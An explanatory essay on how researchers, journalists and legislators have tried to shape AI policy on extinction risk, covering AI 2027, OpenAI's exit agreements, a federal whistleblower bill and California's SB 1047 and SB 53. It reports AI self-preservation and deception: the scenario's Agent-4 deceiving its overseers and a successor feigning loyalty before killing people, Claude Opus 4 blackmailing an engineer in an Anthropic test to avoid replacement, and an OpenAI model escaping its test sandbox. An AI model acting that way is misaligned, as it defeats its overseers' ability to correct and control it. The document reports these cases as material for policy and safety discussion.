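The AI Futures Project, a small Californian non-profit, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on forecasting and governance at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2027, China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. Within weeks OpenBrain has a system that programs better than any human, and by September it has another, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 has also acquired its own goals, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it has been deceiving them. A whistleblower gives a memo about this to The New York Times, and the public is furious.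 A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 when China is only a few months behind.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and it designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. The successor pretends to serve people until it controls enough factories and robots to do without them, then kills them with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control a superintelligence.

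In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained how the authors chose the scenario's details. On the big questions, such as when the systems arrive, whether their goals go wrong and how governments respond, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in many particulars that they knew were individually improbable, such as the AI's exact goals. This matters for readers in government because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written.

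### Who read it, and what followed

Six weeks after the forecast came out, Ross Douthat of The New York Times questioned Kokotajlo about it in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). A few days later Douthat published an interview with Vice President JD Vance, who said he had not heard the Kokotajlo episode but had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

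The story had persuaded Vance, the sitting vice president, to treat a pause as a real question, which very few policy papers achieve. He also gave the same reason for doubt as the committee in the ending where everyone dies. Much of the interview's discussion of AI was about more ordinary matters. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* notes that Douthat at one point set existential risk aside to ask Vance about other downsides.

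Vance is the clearest case of a senior official who said he had read *AI 2027*. Others in Washington were talking about loss of control by then, but it is hard to trace that to the scenario because they had plenty of other sources for the worry. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted a bunker before releasing human-level AI. He announced a bill to require such AI to be aligned with human values. Mark Beall, a lobbyist and former Pentagon official, told the committee that the country was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and one of "humanity against time" towards superintelligence. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's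 *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

*AI 2027* won its authors an audience. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* had contained no draft law, but by the time he testified the group had policies to ask for. In July it had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029, and in August it had proposed slowing American developers by regulation. Of the six steps from persuasion to policy, *AI 2027* certainly reached attention and may have reached belief.

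### How the authors' forecasts moved

Many readers took the title as a prediction. When the authors started drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, which is consistent with later medians because the probability of a later arrival was spread over many years.

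| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, partly because an outside critic found errors in their model and partly because an experiment found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down. They paid a $500 bounty and corrected the errors, but maintained that superhuman programming by 2027 was a serious possibility. Newspapers then reported that the forecasters had postponed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) said that The Guardian and others had made the forecasters sound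 certain of 2027, and had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a newer median.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both authors' dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected.

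By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had less trust in the length of tasks AI can complete as a measure, because nobody knows how long those tasks must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate from that, but their forecast dates hardly changed.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening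 by November. All of them now expected an AI researcher better than the best humans to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The new forecast depends heavily on METR's report. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. Their simpler methods, several of which ignored any further speed-up from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh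 Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical.

Kokotajlo's median estimate moved more than two years later, then most of the way back, within about nineteen months. That supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such estimates are too unstable to base policy on. But even the latest median either author has given since the scenario came out, Lifland's 2035, would leave a government little time to negotiate a treaty. A legislator who ignored *AI 2027* because its authors changed their minds in 2025 would have had to reconsider a year later.

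### Fellowships and advice to agencies

Policy researchers need access to officials, and officials have very little time. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the now-closed Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. Congress also abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so members depend on outsiders for technical advice.

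Researchers can bring their ideas into government by joining its staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funds, places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two and pays their salaries. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar programme since 1973. Fellows draft memos and questions for hearings, and sometimes help write bills.

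In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, some in offices that were writing AI legislation. Critics told him this looked like a conflict of interest, and that the network was steering Congress towards speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing. The foundation also had ties to companies that might benefit from strict licensing rules. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of its grants, had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's leaders was married to Anthropic's president.

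Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the programme does not promote particular policies and that fellows take their instructions from their host offices. This answers the charge that the foundation dictates what fellows write. It doesn't fully answer the worry about selection, because a funder who cares about catastrophic risk can affect what an office hears by helping to choose who is available to work there. Politico documented access and shared views, but not a law that came out differently because of a fellow. For comparison with corporate influence, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

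Researchers also advise agencies directly, as RAND did with Biden's order, or respond to public consultations. Anyone can respond to a consultation, but an official may do no more than skim the response. The UN's recent Global Dialogue on AI governance received 1,534 written submissions. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. One reader used an AI model to check the submissions for meaning instead of exact words, and found that about 7 percent raised loss of control and fewer than 1 percent mentioned extinction or anything close to it.

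### Is research or advocacy the bottleneck?

Those figures come from a dispute over how people who worry about extinction should spend their money and time. Green-Lowe (2025), in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argued that they employ far too many researchers and too few advocates, who take proposals to officials and press for them. Green-Lowe used the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

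The count is a rough one based on job titles and quick judgements, and Green-Lowe did not publish the list. It leaves out government employees and most British groups, which would have added researchers. It also leaves out the ten people at the Center for AI Policy, and counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the result, since the series was partly a fundraiser.

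The argument behind the count is that research helps only by making advocates more effective, so it achieves little when there are few of them. Suppose there are *A* advocates, each with one unit of effect, and each of *R* researchers raises every advocate's effect by a fraction *r*. The total effect is *A*(1 + *rR*). One more researcher adds *rA*, and one more advocate adds 1 + *rR*. Whenever researchers outnumber advocates, an extra advocate therefore adds more than an extra researcher, however large *r* is.

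The weak point in Green-Lowe's argument is the assumption that ideas reach government only through advocates. If Politico's account is right, the people who wrote Biden's order got help with its reporting rules directly from a research organisation. Green-Lowe's count also leaves out researchers who join the government, although they may have more influence than anyone it includes. Not every researcher is suited to advocacy, though *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* uses the term broadly, to include winning court cases, sustaining boycotts and changing voluntary industry standards.

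In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials, and admits to having a stake in the argument. In the US Congress, 40 members (about 7 percent) have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number has been doubling every five and a half months. Segerie counts roughly three who push for safety even to their own disadvantage.

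Segerie cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if companies carry on as they are. Greenblatt first estimated that a strong, well-enforced international agreement would cut this to about 7 percent, then raised that estimate to 19 percent. These are personal judgements, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. Segerie also gives evidence that is easier to check. Companies do not consistently report incidents, and governments have not required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, though experts have recommended it for years.

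Some of Segerie's readers disagreed. One doubted that today's best practices would be enough even if every company followed them, and another pointed out that AI systems which keep learning after release could make current safety tests useless. If they are right, officials would be enforcing the wrong things. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI governance, also warns that badly designed registration or approval rules could burden research and protect large companies without making AI safer. It recommends more research on making specific proposals work, and closer contact between researchers and the people who write the rules. Others fear that raising the alarm without a concrete proposal could backfire, as when worry about AI helped inspire new companies to build it.

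The fate of the compute threshold gives more support to the advocates. Researchers had solved the technical problem well enough for Biden to sign an order, but few people in Washington were prepared to defend it when Trump revoked it. Segerie expects the same weakness in Europe, where the law is in force but officials may not want to punish anyone under it. Yet the advocates had a definition to put into later bills only because researchers had worked it out in advance. Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers, but still wants more research of certain kinds, including experiments that catch AI systems misbehaving and studies of which arguments change officials' minds.

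## The reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements

Researchers and advocates mostly have to work through officials, but a journalist can sometimes change what a company does before any official gets involved. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI was threatening to take back departing employees' stakes in the company unless they promised never to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the practice within a week.

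The agreements mattered to extinction risk because they silenced some of the people who knew most about how carefully OpenAI was working. The company had warned on its recruitment page that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and both leaders of the team responsible for preventing that had just resigned.

### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI employees often get most of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earn over time. Once equity has "vested", they assume it is theirs, like salary they have already been paid. But OpenAI is a private company, so they cannot sell their equity on the stock market and have to wait for a "tender offer", when the company lets them sell.

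People who left OpenAI received termination documents. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that these banned them for life from criticizing the company, or even mentioning that the ban existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. A contract normally gives each side something it did not already have, but employees who agreed to stay silent only got to keep pay they had already earned.

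In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One person asked for another week to study them, and OpenAI refused. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One person consulted a lawyer instead, and OpenAI sent him new documents that threatened to exclude him from future tender offers. He would still own his equity but might never be able to sell it, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken the equity away.

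Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He then shared details of the agreement with Piper.

### How OpenAI answered

Piper's first article came out on Friday 17 May. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, and the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." On Saturday Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologized and said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy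 officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published a second article, along with supporting documents. The most damaging were the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023. They let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who could sell equity in tender offers. Kwon had signed a letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity. Gizmodo read the documents as a sign that Altman had known about the provision after all. His signature does not prove that he read every clause, but OpenAI could no longer dismiss the provision as a leftover from old paperwork.

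OpenAI said the same day that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. On 23 May it wrote to former employees and released most of them from their promises not to criticize the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those with "mutual" agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. OpenAI said that former employees had always been able to sell their equity and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not promise to let its critics sell.

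Some former employees stayed quiet even after their release. One thought the old confidentiality clause still barred any mention of the agreement, and asked OpenAI for permission before discussing it. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

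### Why the company moved within days

The threat was useful to OpenAI only while few people knew about it. Once Vox reported it, anyone considering a job there could see that the company might cancel or freeze a large part of their pay. Current employees held the same equity, and Vox's sources described an uproar among them. Keeping the clause would have made it harder to hire and retain the researchers OpenAI most needed, and the company could drop it with just a letter and some redrafting.

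That suggests a limit on what exposure can do. OpenAI could abandon its exit agreements without delaying a product or losing ground to a rival. Deciding not to train a more powerful model would hurt its business far more, and a few days of bad publicity are unlikely to persuade it to do that.

Two investigations from 2025 fit this pattern. In August, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the article appeared, and within a month the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to hand over information about their companion chatbots. The subject was child safety, but much as with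 OpenAI, a reporter obtained a document that the company could not defend, and the company changed it at once.

In April, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times had reported on a practice more closely related to extinction risk. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside experts now had only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, and it released its next major model, o3, five days later. METR, which tested o3, said it had relatively little time to do so. The article made a serious problem public but did not delay the release. OpenAI was willing to defend the practice, and changing it would have slowed the company down.

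### From the contracts to a bill in Congress

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's first article. Six of them were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction" among the risks. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

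1. not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay that employees have earned;
2. to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

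The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would sometimes have to tolerate leaks. The signatories accepted that staff should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. They also explained that existing law was not enough, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what the signatories feared was legal.

The thirteen signatories disclosed no specific danger themselves. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed them in a line of tech-industry dissenters that includes Frances Haugen, who had copied thousands of pages of internal documents at Facebook and given reporters and legislators evidence to work with. The signatories were asking for the freedom to provide such evidence.

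In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The complaint did not depend on a new AI law, because since 2011 an SEC rule has forbidden companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations of securities law. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the whistleblowers asked the agency to enforce its rules against OpenAI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has worked on whistleblower protection for decades, had received their letter and passed it to reporters.

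In a U.S. Senate letter of July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked Altman twelve questions, including whether OpenAI would refuse to enforce its non-disparagement agreements and whether it would give up the power to block sales in tender offers. The letter's footnotes cite Vox's article on the documents. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) requested the revised contracts and records of every employee who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote that they wanted to know whether "federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

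None of these letters could force OpenAI to act. But NDTV reported that Kwon replied to the five senators that the company would not enforce the agreements, except the mutual ones. OpenAI had already promised this to its former staff and the press, and repeating the promise to Congress made it harder to break quietly.

Grassley introduced an AI whistleblower bill on 15 May 2025, almost exactly a year after Piper's first article. The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has three Republican sponsors and three Democratic ones, including Schatz. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law.

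Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026. An OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and told a government body. A California law covers some such warnings, but only about much larger disasters.

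Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court. They could get their job back, twice their lost wages and compensation for other damage. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that companies could not remove these rights through an employment contract or forced arbitration. So an exit agreement like OpenAI's could no longer stop someone from making a protected report.

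But the bill protects warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or a superior, according to *S. 1792*, Legisletter's guide to it. Someone who gave documents to a reporter, as Piper's sources did, would still depend mainly on anonymity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill also might not cover outside evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

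The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups urging the health committee's chairman to act. By early June 2026 the health committee had not acted on the bill. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. In late August 2026, more than two years after OpenAI changed its contracts, the protections had not become law and supporters were still lobbying for them.

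### What reporters can do

Other reporters can copy Piper's method. She read a termination contract under which employees would keep their vested equity in return for signing. She also read a second agreement, which the company had sent to someone who challenged the first, and found a different threat in it. OpenAI cited its incorporation papers as the source of its authority, so Piper read those too and found Altman's signature at the end. She asked four experts in employment law whether such terms were normal. She also put the contradictions to OpenAI, gave the company a chance to explain itself at each stage, and included its answers in the story.

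Documents stay useful long after the first article about them. In June 2025 two watchdog groups compiled "The OpenAI Files" from court papers, press reports and insiders' accounts, as Nolan (2025) reported. Reporters had already published much of the material, but the compilation put the record of the company's leadership and safety work in one place for officials.

Sources take most of the risk. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in that position can prove retaliation. A careful reporter contacts sources on their personal phones through an encrypted app and agrees with them in advance on what to publish. Before printing a document, the reporter finds out how many people had access to it and removes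 anything that could identify the source's copy. Standard exit papers are fairly safe to publish because many people received them, but a memo about a dangerous test result might have had only six readers, which would make the source much easier to identify.

Journalists can write some of the best stories without a leak, because companies make safety promises in public. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its team working on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received it. When the senators asked, Kwon said, in NDTV's paraphrase, that the company would keep its promise to spend a fifth on "safety-related" research, a much broader purpose.

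In another example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its frontier models' risks. Google called this first release experimental and published a thin report about three weeks later. Reporters noticed that the report was missing, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its promise.

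Reporters can also ask officials what they believe. Many officials discuss AI only in terms of jobs or China, and a direct question makes it harder for them to avoid the subject of extinction. A reporter could ask a minister whether she thinks loss of control could kill everyone, what evidence would persuade her to stop a training run, and whether she has the legal power to stop one. Once an answer is on the record, like the one Vice President Vance gave Douthat about a pause, other legislators can respond to it and voters can hold the official to it.

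Technical findings need the same care as documents. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one test. In the scenario, which Anthropic had invented, the model received information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It had little choice but to use this information or accept being replaced. A headline such as "AI blackmails its makers" omits this context. Dismissing the result as role-play is also misleading, because the test showed what the model would do when its aims and its instructions conflicted. Readers need to know who designed the test, what choices the model had and how often it misbehaved.

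### Access, newsroom budgets and donors

AI companies choose which reporters get interviews, early use of new models and replies before a deadline. Reporters who depend on this access may hesitate to publish something that would end it. But access can also help with later reporting. In 2019, Piper interviewed two of OpenAI's founders, who talked about safety and outside oversight. In 2024, she quoted those interviews alongside her reporting on the agreements that kept former staff quiet.

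Investigations are also slow and expensive. Piper's sources leaked hundreds of pages, which somebody had to read, check and show to lawyers. The five senators began their letter by mentioning "recent reports", which were five articles from three outlets: Vox, The New York Times and The Washington Post. If a few newsrooms cut their technology teams, Congress could lose much of its independent information about what happens inside AI companies.

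Many publishers now earn money from the companies they cover. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, announced a deal with OpenAI on the day Vox published the documents. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox's parent company announced a deal with OpenAI a week later. The New York Times has the opposite conflict, since it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The deals have not stopped critical reporting altogether, though stories that editors never assigned are harder to detect. The Financial Times published Criddle's article a year after signing with OpenAI, and the Journal reported the safety executive's dismissal.

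Philanthropy pays for some of the reporting that newsrooms can't afford. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, trains reporters, helps pay for them to work in established newsrooms and gives grants for investigations. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Critics say these donors are buying coverage that spreads their own fears about AI, and that readers may not realize who is paying. Tarbell replies that donors have no say over what its reporters write and that the newsrooms keep editorial control.

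Even if newsrooms enforce that rule, donors can still increase the number of reporters who cover catastrophic risk instead of, say, AI in hiring. The congressional fellowships raise the same worry about selection. Newsrooms can reduce the problem by disclosing the funding beside each article and by raising money from people who disagree with one another about AI.

Reporters can also rely, where possible, on evidence that readers can check. Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that began in 2018 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. In 2022 it was also due to receive money from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded work on AI risk. A sceptical reader might have discounted Future Perfect's opinions about OpenAI for that reason, but could still read the contracts and see who had signed them.

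## State laws in California and New York, and the campaign money against them

California was already protecting some AI whistleblowers under a broader state law on frontier models while the federal whistleblower bill waited in a Senate committee. States can pass such laws because Congress has not overridden them, and California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The governor vetoed a strict bill that the legislature passed in 2024, then signed a milder one in 2025. New York followed with a similar law. Investors and executives from the AI industry then paid for a campaign to get the federal government to override state laws and to keep one of the legislators behind them out of Congress.

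### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose it and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before.

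The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. No known model was that large at the time. The bill also covered versions of these models that another company made by spending more than $10 million on further training.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. It would not have been allowed to release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from a model acting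 with little human oversight. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were and to be able to cut off the machines training an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

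According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and so did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted national rules instead, to avoid different rules in different states. The chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* and asked lawmakers to deal with real harms before theoretical ones.

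Wiener tried to address critics' objections by amending the bill in August. He dropped a planned regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges against developers who misled the state, and he limited fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, presented the changes as a response to industry, academics and open-source developers in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still objected, mainly on the ground that such rules should be federal. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed testing that objection by asking whether OpenAI would support an otherwise identical federal law.

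The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. The first was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The second was that it did not account for how people used a model, and would have applied the same strict standards to a large system doing basic tasks as to one making critical decisions. The third was that it was not based on an empirical study of where AI systems were heading. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

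But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. In terms of the six steps, his public position was close to that of the bill's supporters, but he rejected the rule.

His demand for evidence is hard to satisfy because the catastrophes in question have not happened. When legislators returned to the subject, a committee analysis quoted a warning that rules based on limited evidence might prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI's abilities jump suddenly (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee).

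### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three of them led the work: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

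Their final report came out in June 2025. It drew on lessons from other industries, such as tobacco, where companies had known about dangers for years before the public did. The experts concluded that governments should "trust but verify". They recommended that developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders be able to test models. They considered training compute a useful first filter for deciding whom to regulate, if combined with other measures. They did not endorse any bill or propose that the state ban the release of dangerous models.

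Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it did little more than protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. After the experts reported, he added requirements for developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors and the Secure AI Project backed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic endorsed it in September. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law adopted key elements of the experts' report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

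| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
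| Before training | Safety protocol, protection against theft, full shutdown | No separate duty |
| Before release | Test, take reasonable care, and withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model and follow the company's own published safety framework |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
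| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose work concerns serious safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Identify large customers and be able to cut them off | None |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The largest concession was on the rule for releasing models. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under SB 1047, releasing the model without reasonable safeguards would have been illegal, and if people were harmed, a court could have decided that the safeguards fell short. SB 53 allows the release if the company's own published framework allows it. The framework has to explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks and what it does about them, and the state can fine the company for not following the framework.

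Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it regulated models by size. SB 53 keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, which exempts small developers from most of the law even if their models are dangerous. So the threshold probably didn't decide the veto. SB 53's lower cost to companies seems to have made the difference. The experts' report also made it easier for Newsom to sign, because he had chosen the experts himself and one of them had been a prominent critic of SB 1047.

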